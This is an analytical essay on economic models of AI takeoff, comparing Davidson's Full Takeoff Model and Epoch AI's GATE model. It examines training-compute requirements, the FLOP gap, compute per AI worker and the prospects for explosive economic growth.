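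The nine objections are more likely to block explosive growth together than any one of them is alone. Erdil and Besiroglu rate five as unlikely to block it and four as very unlikely. If the objections were independent, the chance that none of them blocked it would be between 9% and 57%. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the objections tend to be right or wrong together. They put explosive growth this century at "about as likely as not", or 33% to 66%, if AI that can do most or all jobs arrives this century, and consider anything below 20% unreasonably low.

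Economists who accept the arithmetic can still disagree about how likely explosive growth is. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, Besiroglu gave it a 65% chance once AI automates the vast majority of tasks, while the economist Matt Clancy gave it 10% to 20%, with most of that probability at the low end of the explosive range. After Epoch AI had built *GATE*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) found it hard to justify near-certainty in either direction in *AI and explosive growth redux*.

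## Davidson's Full Takeoff Model

Erdil and Besiroglu start with AI that can already do every job. Davidson's 2023 model covers the years before that, when AI can do some tasks but not others, and each year's AI helps build the next year's. Compute per worker has little effect on the model's dates because Davidson expects training to need so much computation that anyone who can train the AI can also run a vast number of copies.

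Davidson defines "takeoff" as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. Cognitive tasks include all the mental parts of work, such as a plumber's diagnosis of a leak, and are weighted by the wages people earned from them in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably deploy the AI within a year if they made it a priority. In this section, full automation means that AI could do all cognitive tasks, whether or not robots can do the physical ones.

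### How the model moves through time

The model repeats a short cycle:

1. Multiply the money spent on the largest training run by the FLOP each dollar buys and by the efficiency of algorithms. This gives the run's effective compute.
2. Convert that effective compute into the share of tasks AI can do, using a fixed curve.
3. Check, for each of those tasks, whether the world has enough chips to run AI workers in place of all the people doing it. If so, AI takes over the task and the people move to others.
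4. Calculate how much human workers, AI workers and capital produce together.
5. Use that output to pay for more chips and more research, which makes chips cheaper and algorithms more efficient. The next training run is therefore larger.

*Description of the Full Takeoff Model* divides the fourth step into three production functions, for goods and services, hardware research, and software research. Population and general technology follow fixed trends, so the only research AI speeds up is on chips and algorithms. Davidson concedes in *Takeoff speeds report*, the first part of the full report, that the stock of machines and buildings therefore grows too slowly to be realistic after full automation.

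Investment jumps when companies and governments "wake up" to AI's value, which Davidson assumes will happen once AI could readily automate 6% of tasks. From then on, spending on hardware research grows 17% a year instead of 4%, and spending on software research 25% instead of 20%. World spending on chips doubles about every three years. The largest training run also takes a share of the world's chips that doubles or triples each year until it reaches a cap. (Growth rates in this section are continuous, except where they appear as multiples.)

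Two rules convert research into progress:

price-performance ∝ (cumulative hardware research)^5.2

algorithmic efficiency ∝ (cumulative software research)^1.25

In Davidson's model, each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research yields about 5.2 doublings of hardware price-performance. Davidson calculated this figure by dividing the annual growth in graphics chips' price-performance from 2006 to 2022 (28%) by the annual growth in cumulative research spending (5.4%). The same calculation gives 7.1 for 1970 to 2008 and 4.3 for 2008 to 2018. The model lowers the 5.2 figure as chips approach physical limits.

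The software figure is much less certain. Data on image recognition suggested 2.5, but Davidson halved it, in line with Bio Anchors. Algorithms have improved so fast since then that the halving now looks like a mistake.

### Best guesses

| Input | Best guess |
|---|---|
| Training requirement for all cognitive tasks | 10³⁶ FLOP |
| Effective FLOP gap | 4 OOMs, so 20% of tasks need 10³² FLOP |
| Compute per worker | 10¹⁶ FLOP/s |
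| Doublings of price-performance per doubling of hardware research | 5.2 |
| Doublings of algorithmic efficiency per doubling of software research | 1.25 |

The first three rows assume 2020 algorithms. The training requirement comes from Bio Anchors, raised by one order of magnitude because doing every cognitive task is harder than transforming the economy.

With these inputs, full automation arrives in 2044 and takeoff lasts five years. Without any help from AI in research or production, takeoff would last 14 years. Davidson's 2.5-fold speed-up is a rough overall figure that varies a good deal between scenarios.

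| Scenario | Takeoff with AI's help | Without it | Speed-up (calculated here) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low training requirement | 3.7 years | 16.5 years | 4.5× |
| Medium requirement | 5.0 years | 14.0 years | 2.8× |
| High requirement | 15.7 years | 63.6 years | 4.1× |
| Medium, other inputs favouring fast takeoff | 0.4 years | 0.9 years | 2.3× |
| Medium, other inputs favouring slow takeoff | 27.0 years | 46.5 years | 1.7× |

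### Results from 10,000 runs

Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduces a website where anyone can change the model's inputs. Epoch AI also wrote the model's code and ran the simulations. The main Monte Carlo analysis draws the training requirement from the adjusted Bio Anchors distribution, with a median near 10³⁶ FLOP. A second analysis uses a median near 10³¹ FLOP.

| Percentile | Full automation, median 10³⁶ | Takeoff | Full automation, median 10³¹ | Takeoff |
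|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2030 | 0.8 years | 2027 | 0.5 years |
| 20% | 2033 | 1.2 years | 2029 | 0.7 years |
| 50% | 2043 | 2.9 years | 2034 | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 2070 | 7.6 years | 2044 | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 2100 or later | 12.5 years | 2055 | 6.1 years |

The takeoff columns include only runs that reach full automation by 2100. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives slightly different medians for the main analysis, 2045 and 3.6 years.

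The median takeoff is shorter than the five years that the best-guess parameters give, for two reasons. Redrawing the combinations that implied that too much automation had already happened lowers the median gap from 4 OOMs to 3.3. Many draws also make research on chips and algorithms easier to automate than the rest of the economy, so AI has taken over much of that research by the time it can do 20% of all tasks.

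For most inputs, half the draws fall between Davidson's conservative value and his best guess, and half between his best guess and his aggressive value, so the simulation never uses values outside that range. Davidson also suspects he made the inputs too strongly correlated, which would exaggerate the extremes. His personal forecast keeps the median at three years but raises the 90th percentile to 20 years, because the model leaves out delays in putting AI to use. He also thinks a takeoff of under a year is more likely than the model implies, because AI's abilities might improve suddenly.

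### What a higher training requirement does to the date

Davidson compared his model with Bio Anchors for three training requirements, widening the gap as the requirement rises.

| Training requirement | Gap | Requirement for 20% of tasks (calculated here) | Bio Anchors | Davidson's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10³³ FLOP | 3 OOMs | 10³⁰ FLOP | 2043 | 2038 |
| 10³⁶ FLOP | 4 OOMs | 10³² FLOP | 2050 | 2044 |
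| 10³⁹ FLOP | 6 OOMs | 10³³ FLOP | 2062 | 2050 |

A millionfold increase in the requirement delays full automation by 12 years in Davidson's model, or two years per order of magnitude. The same increase delays transformative AI by 19 years in Bio Anchors. (Davidson lists the difference between the two models in the last row as eight years, but the dates are 12 years apart.) The two columns measure different things, since full automation is a higher bar than transformative AI.

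The third column shows why Davidson's dates move less. When the full requirement rises by six OOMs, the requirement for 20% of tasks rises by only three. AI that can do those tasks still arrives fairly early and then helps with the harder part. At his best guesses, Davidson attributes about six years of the difference from Bio Anchors to this help and about two to faster growth in training budgets.

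### Which inputs matter most

Davidson also moved each input from its conservative to its aggressive value, leaving the others alone. He ranked these seven as the most important for the length of takeoff:

1. the training requirement
2. the effective FLOP gap
3. how much progress is lost when more researchers work in parallel
4. the returns to software research
5. how much easier AI research is to automate than the rest of the economy
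6. how strongly the tasks AI can't do hold up research
7. how far developers can reduce the training requirement by letting AI think for longer

Neither compute per worker nor the returns to hardware research is on the list.

The ranking applies to takeoff speed, and an input can affect the date of full automation quite differently. For instance, a wider gap lengthens takeoff but can bring full automation sooner. Davidson's figures allow a rough comparison of how some other inputs affect the date.

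| Change | Effect on the date of full automation |
|---|---|
| Median training requirement falls from about 10³⁶ to 10³¹ FLOP | About 10 years sooner |
| Developers can replace training compute with running compute | About 5 years sooner |
| Returns to software research double, from 1.25 to 2.5 | About 3 years sooner |
| Price-performance doubles every 1.7 years instead of every 3, for 12 years | About 2 years sooner (calculated here) |

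Of these four, the training requirement has the largest effect on both dates and speed. The last row is based on the assumption that each extra OOM of effective compute saves two years, as in the comparison with Bio Anchors. It uses the pace Epoch AI has measured since 2023 rather than the pace Davidson expected before wake-up.

Hardware has little effect on takeoff because chip research responds slowly to new spending. If cumulative spending grew 17% a year, price-performance would double every nine months. But cumulative spending includes decades of earlier research, so a sudden rise in the yearly budget increases it only slowly. Davidson calculates that price-performance would need more than ten years to reach the new pace, and takeoff is usually over by then. The median doubling times in the simulations show the same delay.

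| Years before full automation | Price-performance doubles in | Algorithmic efficiency doubles in | World output doubles in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 years | 2.9 years | 21 years |
| 5 | 2.7 years | 2.4 years | 8.4 years |
| 2 | 1.2 years | 1.2 years | 2.4 years |
| 1 | 0.3 years | 0.2 years | 0.7 years |

In the model, hardware progress speeds up sharply only in the last two years, once AI is doing much of the research. Davidson worries that this delay is too long, because a real wake-up might begin with a one-time jump in research budgets. He also thinks output grows too fast, because the model deploys new AI immediately.

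In a simpler version of the model that leaves out AI's help, using a larger share of the world's chips covers one of the gap's four OOMs. Everything else covers the remaining three at about 0.4 OOMs a year, so takeoff lasts about eight years. Halving the rate of hardware progress would add about two years (calculated here).

Epoch AI calls this ranking "a superficial sensitivity analysis" on its website. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, an unnamed reviewer proposed averaging each input's effect over many values of the others, and testing inputs in pairs. This would help with compute per worker, for example, because its effect depends almost entirely on the training requirement.

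### Why there are usually enough chips to run the AI

The chips that train a model can run it afterwards. After a run of T FLOP lasting t seconds, with compute per worker of c, the number of AI workers they can support is:

N = T / (t × c)

The table uses this formula with a training run of 10⁷ seconds, about four months. The calculations in the rest of this section are new unless a source is named.

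| Training requirement | AI workers at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s each | AI workers at 10¹⁸ FLOP/s each |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁸ FLOP | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| 10³¹ FLOP | 100 million | 1 million |
| 10³³ FLOP | 10 billion | 100 million |
| 10³⁶ FLOP | 10 trillion | 100 billion |

At Davidson's best guesses, the training chips alone could replace the world's roughly one billion knowledge workers, even if each AI worker needed 10,000 times as much compute as he estimates. If each AI worker needs 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, training must require at least 10³² FLOP for the chips to replace all of these workers, and a requirement of 10²⁸ FLOP would leave enough chips to replace only one in 10,000. The 10³² FLOP threshold rises in proportion to compute per worker.

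Using other chips as well would increase the number of AI workers, but not by enough to change the overall conclusion. Davidson thinks the largest training run could realistically use up to 10% of the world's computation in a year. At that limit, all the world's chips could run about three times as many AI workers as the table shows.

Davidson accepts that compute for running AIs is scarce when the training requirement is low. He thinks there might be too few AI workers even to speed up AI research much if the requirement is below 10²⁸ FLOP. The second Monte Carlo analysis, with a median near 10³¹ FLOP, therefore includes many runs in which compute per worker could delay automation.

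The estimate of ten trillion AI workers also assumes that better algorithms reduce the compute needed to run AI as quickly as they reduce the compute needed to train it. If three OOMs of the progress towards 10³⁶ effective FLOP came from training methods that didn't reduce the compute needed to run AI, the same chips could run ten billion AI workers. That would still be ten times the number of knowledge workers, down from 10,000 times.

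However, Davidson's count is conservative in one respect, because it allots every AI worker the computation needed for the most demanding task, while the model assumes that AI can do many tasks with far less.

The price of an AI worker could matter even when the number of chips doesn't. Davidson argues that AI will undercut people almost as soon as it can do their work. He notes that a chip that performed 10¹⁴ FLOP/s rented for $1 an hour, so if matching a brain takes 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, an AI worker would cost $10 an hour. At his own best guess of 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, it would cost $100 an hour, more than most people earn. If price-performance doubled every three years, that would fall to about $1 after twenty years, even without better algorithms. The argument is therefore fairly safe for automation in the 2040s and weaker for this decade. Davidson adds that a rush for chips could push prices up, and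 that the first AI able to do a task may be expensive to run.

### Where compute per worker comes back in

Developers with spare compute for running AI can use some of it to make up for a smaller training run. Davidson describes a training run of 10³⁴ FLOP, a hundred times too small for full automation. The chips used for it could run 100 billion fully capable AI workers, if such workers existed. If the weaker AI gets only a hundredth as much done with the same computation, it still matches the output of a billion fully capable workers. Davidson thinks such trades could cut the training requirement by one to three orders of magnitude, possibly more.

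With the exchange rate in this example, the run needed to match N fully capable workers is

T = √(N × c × t × T_full)

where T_full is the original training requirement. Compute per worker now affects the date of automation, but only through a square root. A tenfold increase in c raises the necessary training run by half an OOM, which delays automation by about a year at two years per OOM. Without the trade, the same increase would have no effect at a requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP.

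The reviewer thought the model should include this trade by default because it is so important and so likely in practice. In the reviewer's own analysis, the saving was at most about three orders of magnitude.

Compute per worker also affects how fast algorithms improve after full automation. In one of Davidson's examples, training requires 10³² FLOP, and a tenth of the training chips can run 100 million AI researchers. He guesses that doubling algorithmic efficiency will then take four million researcher-years, a hundred times as many as in the early 2020s. The 100 million AI researchers would do that in about two weeks, though Davidson says a month. If each one needed ten times as much compute, the same chips would run a tenth as many, and the doubling would take about five months.

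Whether progress then keeps speeding up depends on the returns to research, not on compute per worker. With returns of 1.25, doubling cumulative research makes algorithms 2.4 times as efficient, so the same chips run 2.4 times as many AI researchers. The next doubling needs twice as much work, but the larger workforce finishes it in 16% less time. If returns were below 1, each doubling would take longer than the last. Davidson's range for returns, 0.8 to 5, includes both outcomes.

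### The training requirement in 2026

Davidson put the largest training run of July 2022 at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. By Crox's measure, effective compute has since grown 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. If that pace held through 2026, the largest run is now about 10²⁹ effective FLOP, compared with about 10²⁷ at the expected pace.

Training runs have probably passed 10²⁸ FLOP, and AI still can't do every cognitive task, as Epoch AI's trials on its own staff's work showed. A training requirement of 10²⁸ FLOP, at which AI workers would be scarcest, therefore looks too low.

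If training compute grew fivefold a year from Davidson's 2022 figure, the largest run is now about 4 × 10²⁷ physical FLOP, or 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s over four months. If each AI worker uses as much compute as GPT-5 does on software tasks, 3 trillion to 170 trillion FLOP/s, those chips could run between 2 million and 120 million workers. Davidson's formula gives only one million. His best guess for compute per worker therefore seems too high for the tasks AI can already do, though it may not be too high for other tasks.

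The distance from 10²⁹ effective FLOP to full automation is harder to estimate. The model's curve puts the requirement for automating 1% of tasks half a gap below the requirement for 20%, which is 10³⁰ FLOP with the best guesses, so AI should now be able to do slightly less than 1%. Davidson values 1% of cognitive tasks at about $500 billion a year in wages. Li and Bye project that the leading AI developers will reach $1 trillion in revenue by the end of 2027, after a year of fivefold growth, which implies about $200 billion now. That is 0.4% of the wages paid for cognitive tasks, close to what the curve predicts.

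However, revenue is a poor guide to AI's ability, because AI often costs far less than the labour it replaces and organisations take time to adopt it. The spread of AI in mathematics research suggests that in some fields it can do far more than 1% of the work. The next table shows the full requirement inferred from the curve under different assumptions about what today's AI can do.

| Share of tasks AI could readily do now | Gap | Implied training requirement | AI workers at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s each |
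|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 OOMs | 10³⁵ FLOP | 1 trillion |
| 20% | 4 OOMs | 10³³ FLOP | 10 billion |
| 20% | 2 OOMs | 10³¹ FLOP | 100 million |

Running compute remains abundant in the first two cases, even though the second assumes that AI could already do a fifth of all cognitive work. In the third, AI able to do everything would arrive when the chips that trained it could replace only a tenth of the world's knowledge workers. The minimal model's rule would then apply, so needing ten times as much compute per worker would delay replacing the rest by 3.3 doublings of running compute.

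At the recent pace, the largest training run would reach the dividing line of 10³² FLOP in late 2029. Compute per worker therefore matters most to people who expect full automation within about three years. People who expect full automation later can mostly ignore compute per worker when estimating the date, if Davidson's formula is roughly right.

The faster growth in effective compute affects the date more than any plausible change in compute per worker. At the recent pace, effective compute would reach even the original requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP in 2033, eleven years before Davidson's best guess, without any speedup from AI's help with research. But training runs can't keep growing this much faster than the supply of chips, so 2033 is too early for that requirement unless the speedup makes up the difference.

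### Evidence for a gap of four OOMs

The gap is much harder to check than the growth of training runs, because nobody has yet built AI that can do all the tasks. Davidson combined several kinds of indirect evidence.

| Evidence | Suggested gap |
|---|---|
| Differences between fields in the training compute AI needs | About 5 OOMs, possibly 8 |
| Improvement with more training compute within one field | About 5 OOMs |
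| Brain size and ability across animals | About 3 OOMs |
| Brain size and IQ among people | 2 to 3 OOMs |
| Tasks where feedback takes months instead of seconds | More than 5 OOMs |
| Difficulty of automating only part of a job | Narrower than otherwise |

The IQ estimate shows how speculative this is. Davidson assumes that a 10% larger brain adds about 4.5 IQ points. A tenfold increase takes 24 such steps, which add about 110 points, the difference between an IQ of 45 and one of 155. Training compute rises with the square of a model's size, so a model ten times larger needs two OOMs more compute. Davidson raised the result slightly because AI's strengths are more uneven than people's, as with a calculator that multiplies better than anyone but can't do most jobs.

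The reviewer thought this method stretched the evidence, because people with larger brains don't learn from more experience. Without that assumption, the gap is one order of magnitude, as Davidson also notes.

A more serious objection is that the time AI took to get from beginner to champion at Go is weak evidence of the distance between the easiest and hardest jobs, because AI has already passed the best people in some fields while barely starting in others. The reviewer also objected to how Davidson combined the evidence, since several of the estimates are lower bounds and averaging lower bounds produces a number that is too low. The largest should count most. Davidson notes, for example, that AI trained by trial and error has needed about four OOMs more computation than a language model of similar size. If that comes on top of a gap of more than four OOMs among language tasks, the total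 could exceed eight.

Davidson's case for a narrower gap rests partly on how organisations work. An AI that can write a presentation from a carefully formatted plan is of little use if someone has to prepare that plan first. Firms may therefore automate few jobs until AI can do nearly all of each one, and many jobs may reach that point together. The gap also can't be wider than the distance from today's AI to full automation, so the training requirement sets an upper limit. Davidson would put the gap at 2 to 3 OOMs if the requirement were only 10³⁰ FLOP, and at 5 to 6 OOMs if it were 10³⁸ FLOP or more.

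The reviewer's point about lower bounds seems right, and it favours a gap wider than four orders of magnitude and a slower takeoff. The practical barriers have the opposite effect, but nobody has measured how large it is. The reviewer expected a slower takeoff than Davidson's if a model of this kind is right, but saw a good chance that some new technique would bring full automation much sooner. Davidson put the chance of a large sudden jump around human-level ability at about 6%.

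The reviewer also questioned the model's use of effective compute, which multiplies hardware by algorithmic efficiency and so assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of computation at every scale. In one comparison, transformers, the design behind today's language models, had a larger advantage over an older design in larger training runs. Extrapolated from 10²⁴ to 10³⁶ FLOP, the difference is about 150-fold. At two years per order of magnitude, one such breakthrough would bring full automation about four years closer.

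### What to hold fixed when the gap changes

The gap can widen in two ways: the easy tasks can be easier, or the hard tasks can be harder. The table starts with the best guesses and widens the gap from four OOMs to seven each way.

| Case | 1% of tasks | 20% of tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best guess, gap of 4 OOMs | 10³⁰ FLOP | 10³² FLOP | 10³⁶ FLOP |
| Gap of 7 OOMs, full requirement fixed | 10²⁵·⁵ FLOP | 10²⁹ FLOP | 10³⁶ FLOP |
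| Gap of 7 OOMs, requirement for 20% fixed | 10²⁸·⁵ FLOP | 10³² FLOP | 10³⁹ FLOP |

In the second row, AI starts helping with research much earlier, so full automation comes sooner. Davidson's claim that a slower takeoff means an earlier date rests on this comparison. But the second row also implies that AI could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks today, work that Davidson values at about $10 trillion a year. That is hard to reconcile with AI revenue of about $200 billion, even allowing for low prices and slow adoption.

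In the third row, the hardest tasks need a thousand times as much training compute, which lengthens takeoff and tends to delay full automation. Oddly, the requirement for 1% of tasks falls by a factor of about 30, even though only the assumption about the hardest tasks has changed. The requirement for the 6% of tasks that triggers wake-up also falls, so investment surges earlier. Both requirements fall because the whole curve is calculated from the training requirement and the gap, with the distance from 1% to 20% always set to half the distance from 20% to 100%.

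Davidson used that proportion even though he thinks the first distance is probably at least as long as the second, because equal distances would have ruled out some scenarios he wanted to test. For example, with a full requirement of 10³⁰ FLOP and a gap of four OOMs, equal distances would mean that AI could do 1% of tasks after a training run of 10²² FLOP. Developers had passed that size long before 2022 without anything like that economic effect.

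A slow takeoff can also have causes other than a wide gap. If the tasks AI can't do hold up research more than Davidson assumes, AI contributes less along the way, so takeoff lasts longer and full automation comes later. Davidson's rule that a slower takeoff means an earlier date therefore holds only when the gap changes and everything else, including the full requirement, stays fixed. He concludes that full automation will probably come after 2060 only if the training requirement is very high and the gap is narrow, so that AI offers little help until it can do almost everything.

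## GATE, a model with chosen investment

Davidson fixed in advance how fast spending on chips and research would grow once investors woke up to AI. Epoch AI's 2025 model, *GATE*, instead calculates the spending that would leave people best off over the long run. If chips improve more slowly than expected, or each AI worker needs more computation, the model's economy can respond by investing more, so projected growth may move less than the input did. (Calculations in this section that name no source are new and use the model's published equations and defaults.)

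### Five uses for the world's output

In GATE, an imaginary planner runs the economy, dividing each year's output among consumption, ordinary capital, AI chips, research on better chips and research on better algorithms. The planner also divides the world's computing power between training AI and running it. The planner aims to maximize total satisfaction from consumption over time, discounting future satisfaction at 5% a year. An extra dollar of consumption adds less satisfaction when people are richer.

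Economists often use a planner so that they don't have to describe every market. The economist Ben Golub, whose review Epoch AI published, notes that sufficiently complete markets would reach the same result. Research is the exception, because some of its benefits go to people who didn't pay for it.

No formula gives the best plan, so a computer starts with a guess and keeps adjusting it to raise satisfaction. The plan has 800 numbers to choose, five for each of 160 years, and the search sometimes stops at a poor answer. Epoch AI advises users who get a strange result to change an input slightly and see whether the result changes a lot. Sensitivity tests need the same precaution, because a jump in the results may come from the search rather than the input.

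Output depends on labour and capital, with exponents of 0.65 and 0.35. Labour combines many tasks using the rho formula from the minimal model. Rho is −0.65, so bottlenecks are somewhat stronger than at Davidson's best guess. General technology never improves, so all growth comes from adding capital, people and AI workers.

### What an AI worker needs, task by task

The model lines up all tasks from the easiest for AI, at position 0, to the hardest, at position 1. The number of AI workers on task i is the computing power assigned to it divided by the compute per worker:

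N_i = C_i / R_i

R_i = 10^(15 + 9i) × max(1, F_i / C_T)^2

F_i is the training requirement for task i, and C_T is the size of the largest training run so far. The first factor in R_i is the minimum computation an AI worker needs. The second is a penalty for tasks that training alone hasn't yet reached.

Without the penalty, compute per worker rises from 10¹⁵ FLOP a year (about 3 × 10⁷ FLOP/s) for the easiest task to 10²⁴ FLOP a year (about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s) for the hardest. The low end is based on software that reads printed characters, which needs about a million operations per character and might process 20 characters a second. For the high end, *GATE* starts with Carlsmith's estimate for the brain and adds one to two orders of magnitude because the brain is very efficient.

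The model starts in 2025 with 10²⁸ FLOP a year for running AI. The table shows how many workers this compute would support if all of it went to a single task. The costs are based on 2025 algorithms and a starting price of one dollar for 10¹⁸ FLOP a year.

| Position of task | Least compute per worker (FLOP a year) | AI workers | Chip cost per worker | Chip cost when AI can first do the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
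| 0.1 | 8 × 10¹⁵ | 1.3 trillion | 1 cent | $800 |
| 0.3 | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 20 billion | 50 cents | $50,000 |
| 0.5 | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 320 million | $32 | $3.2 million |
| 0.7 | 2 × 10²¹ | 5 million | $2,000 | $200 million |
| 1 | 10²⁴ | 10,000 | $1 million | $100 billion |

On the hardest tasks, 10,000 AI workers would be negligible compared with 3.6 billion human workers. The starting figure of 10²⁸ FLOP a year is now too low. If all the AI chips in the world in January 2026 ran models at the efficiency Epoch AI assumed for OpenAI's, they would supply about 10²⁹ FLOP a year, enough for only 100,000 AI workers on those tasks.

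Epoch AI considers the compute requirements for the easiest and hardest tasks each uncertain by about two orders of magnitude in either direction. For the hardest tasks, this means the original chips could run anywhere from 100 to a million workers. The model allows an even wider range, because users set the requirement for the easiest task and the rise from easiest to hardest separately. With both settings at their extremes, the hardest task needs anywhere from 10²⁰ FLOP a year, at which the same chips run 100 million workers, to 10²⁸, at which they run one.

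Most tasks need far less compute than the hardest ones. If training were not a constraint, 10²⁸ FLOP a year could match the entire human workforce on the easiest 53% of tasks. Matching it on all tasks would take about 1.7 × 10³² FLOP a year, roughly 17,000 times as much, and almost all of that would go to the hardest tasks.

### Paying for weak training with more running compute

Because of the penalty in the formula, compute per worker falls as the largest training run grows. If that run is ten times too small for a task, AI can still do it with a hundred times the usual running compute. This works only up to 100,000 times the usual amount, which makes up for a training run about 300 times too small. The last column of the table shows compute per worker at that limit.

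The formula gives a plausible figure for the tasks AI was learning to do in 2025. A task just past position 0.1, with the full penalty, needs about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP a year. GPT-5's compute use on METR's software tasks, scaled to a year at a human pace, is between 10²⁰ and 5 × 10²¹ FLOP. This is only a rough check, since nobody knows where those tasks belong on the scale.

The penalty also reduces the effect of an error in compute per worker. The model puts the full training requirement at 10³⁶·⁵ FLOP, but a training run of 10³⁴ FLOP is enough for even the hardest task, because extra running compute can make up for less training. Suppose the world can by then also use 10³⁴ FLOP a year to run AI. Each worker on the hardest task needs 10²⁹ FLOP a year, so this supports 100,000 workers. If training and running compute then both grow tenfold, there is ten times as much compute to run workers and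 each needs a hundredth as much, so the number of workers rises a thousandfold.

Effective compute therefore has to grow by only a third of an order of magnitude to make up for a tenfold error in compute per worker. That takes about four months at the 10.7-fold yearly growth that Crox measured, or ten months at the slower pace of about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year in Davidson's simple example.

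The result depends on the exchange rate between training and running compute. *GATE* assumes that one order of magnitude of training compute can replace two of running compute, with a range of one to four. At a rate of one, a tenfold error takes half an order of magnitude to make up, as in Davidson's example, and at a rate of four it takes a fifth. Once training has fully caught up with a task, the penalty disappears and the same error again takes a full order of magnitude to make up. But by then AI workers would be so plentiful that the error would hardly matter.

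Golub wanted a clearer justification for this part of the model. Developers generally charge the most per token for their largest models, so it isn't obvious that more training makes a worker cheaper. Presumably a stronger model needs fewer attempts and less reasoning, but estimates of that saving are based on a few studies of particular techniques.

### Hardware progress that money can buy

In the minimal model, hardware price-performance follows a trend whatever anyone spends. In *GATE*, its growth rate depends on research:

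growth rate of H = θ × H^(−φ) × I^λ × (OOMs left before the ceiling / OOMs left in 2025)

H is hardware price-performance, measured as the FLOP a year that one dollar of hardware provides, and I is yearly spending on hardware research. The exponents λ and φ work as in Erdil and Besiroglu's research equation, and θ makes the equation fit the starting growth rate. The model starts with research spending of $100 billion a year and H growing at a continuous rate of 27.5% a year, which doubles it every 2.5 years.

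With λ at 0.14, doubling the research budget raises the growth rate by only 10%, from 27.5% to about 30%. Even so, the planner can offset a mildly worse trend quite cheaply. If price-performance started out doubling every three years, the slow end of Epoch AI's range, raising the budget from $100 billion to about $350 billion would restore the original pace, at an extra cost of 0.2% of world output. But offsetting a trend half as fast as the original would take $14 trillion a year.

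The model's default trend is too slow for recent years. Epoch AI has measured a doubling time of 1.7 years since 2023, shorter than the two to three years given in the model's documentation. Under the model's equation, matching that pace from the default settings would take about 15 times as much research spending. A more likely explanation is that the starting growth rate is too low.

The ceiling on H is 10²³ FLOP a year per dollar, five orders of magnitude above the starting value. Epoch AI calculated it from an estimate of the maximum energy efficiency of today's type of chip, assuming that electricity gets ten times cheaper and a chip lasts ten years. But the efficiency figure is for 4-bit arithmetic, while the starting value is roughly an H100's speed on 16-bit numbers. Using 16-bit numbers for both would shrink the gap to about four orders of magnitude.

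Lowering the ceiling matters little at first. If research spending rises just enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, the first tenfold improvement takes 9.3 years with the higher ceiling and 9.6 with the lower one. A thousandfold improvement takes 38 years with the higher ceiling and 46 with the lower one. The ceiling therefore affects slow scenarios far more than the fast ones the model usually produces.

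### The price of buying chips in a hurry

The planner can also respond to worse hardware by buying more chips, though buying them quickly costs more. Let x be the year's chip purchases as a share of the existing stock, both measured in computing power. The total cost, as a multiple of what the existing stock would cost at list price, is

((1 + 2x)^4 − 1) / 8

Adding 10% to the stock costs about a third more than the list price, and doubling it costs ten times the list price.

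At the starting values, spending $200 billion a year buys chips equal to 128% of the existing stock. About 30% of the stock fails each year, so the total grows at a continuous rate of 98%, or 2.7-fold a year. That is close to the 2.6-fold growth Epoch AI has measured in the world's computing capacity. Spending 125 times as much, $25 trillion, would buy only 4.3 times as many chips.

These rising costs reduce the effect of worse hardware. If a dollar bought half as much computing power, $200 billion would buy 22% less rather than 50% less, because expanding more slowly avoids the steepest part of the cost curve. If a dollar bought a tenth as much, purchases would fall by 60% and the growth rate of the stock would fall from 98% to 21%. The planner could restore the original growth by spending ten times as much, $2 trillion, which is under 2% of world output.

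Extra spending can make up for worse hardware only for a while. The compute stock grows faster than price-performance, so the cost of sustaining that growth roughly doubles every year. If the cost starts at $200 billion, it reaches a quarter of today's world output in about seven years, and if it starts at $2 trillion, it gets there more than three years sooner. After that, spending can no longer compensate, so a model with chosen investment mostly delays the effect of an error in the hardware trend rather than removing it.

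### Which defaults the model uses

Several defaults in the paper's tables differ from those in its explanatory text. Epoch AI's current documentation matches the tables on all but one of these defaults.

| Setting | Paper's tables | Paper's text | Current default |
|---|---|---|---|
| World output at the start | $110 trillion | $105 trillion | $110 trillion |
| Yearly spending on software research | $5 billion | $10 billion | $5 billion |
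| Response of algorithms to research spending (λ) | 0.0625 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Greatest possible gain from algorithms | 10,000-fold | 100,000-fold | 10,000-fold |
| FLOP gap as a share of the remaining distance | 55% | 52% | 55% |
| How fast extra consumption loses value | 1.45 | 1.45 or 1.5 | 1.45 |

A less visible disagreement, over the overall return to research (λ/φ), may matter more. Epoch AI lists this return as 5.2 for hardware and 1.25 for software, the same as Davidson's best guesses, but the exponents in the paper imply only 1.8 and 0.44. The paper sets φ to fit a λ of 0.4, then lowers λ to 0.14 to allow for the rising cost of researchers, without adjusting φ. The current settings list the ratios directly, so the defaults are now 5.2 and 1.25.

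The difference matters for software because only the higher ratio is above one, the level needed for progress to keep speeding up. For hardware, both ratios are above one. After a tenfold improvement in chips, keeping progress at 27.5% would take about 8 times the original research budget with the higher ratio and 17 times with the lower one.

The starting rate for algorithms also seems too high for its stated justification. Epoch AI chose a doubling time of 16 months and converted it to 70% a year. That is about right for growth compounded annually, but the equation uses continuous rates, and a continuous rate of 70% means doubling every 12 months. The hardware rate doesn't have this problem. Actual algorithmic progress has been faster than either figure, so the error makes the model more accurate.

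### Rapid growth with most tasks still human

Potlogea and Ho published the main simulation results in June 2025. With the default settings, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks. Explosive growth, above 30% a year, requires automating somewhere between 50% and 70% of tasks. Potlogea and Ho had expected bottlenecks to hold growth back more, but even a much more negative rho usually did not prevent the acceleration.

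These growth rates depend on both the speed and extent of automation. With rho at −0.65, going from 10% to 30% automation can raise the labour input at most 1.9-fold, provided AI labour is plentiful at both points and displaced workers move to other tasks. If capital keeps pace, that gain can support growth of 20% a year for three and a half years. Spread over 20 years, it would add only about 3% a year. The surge therefore requires the planner's heavy investment as well as capable AI.

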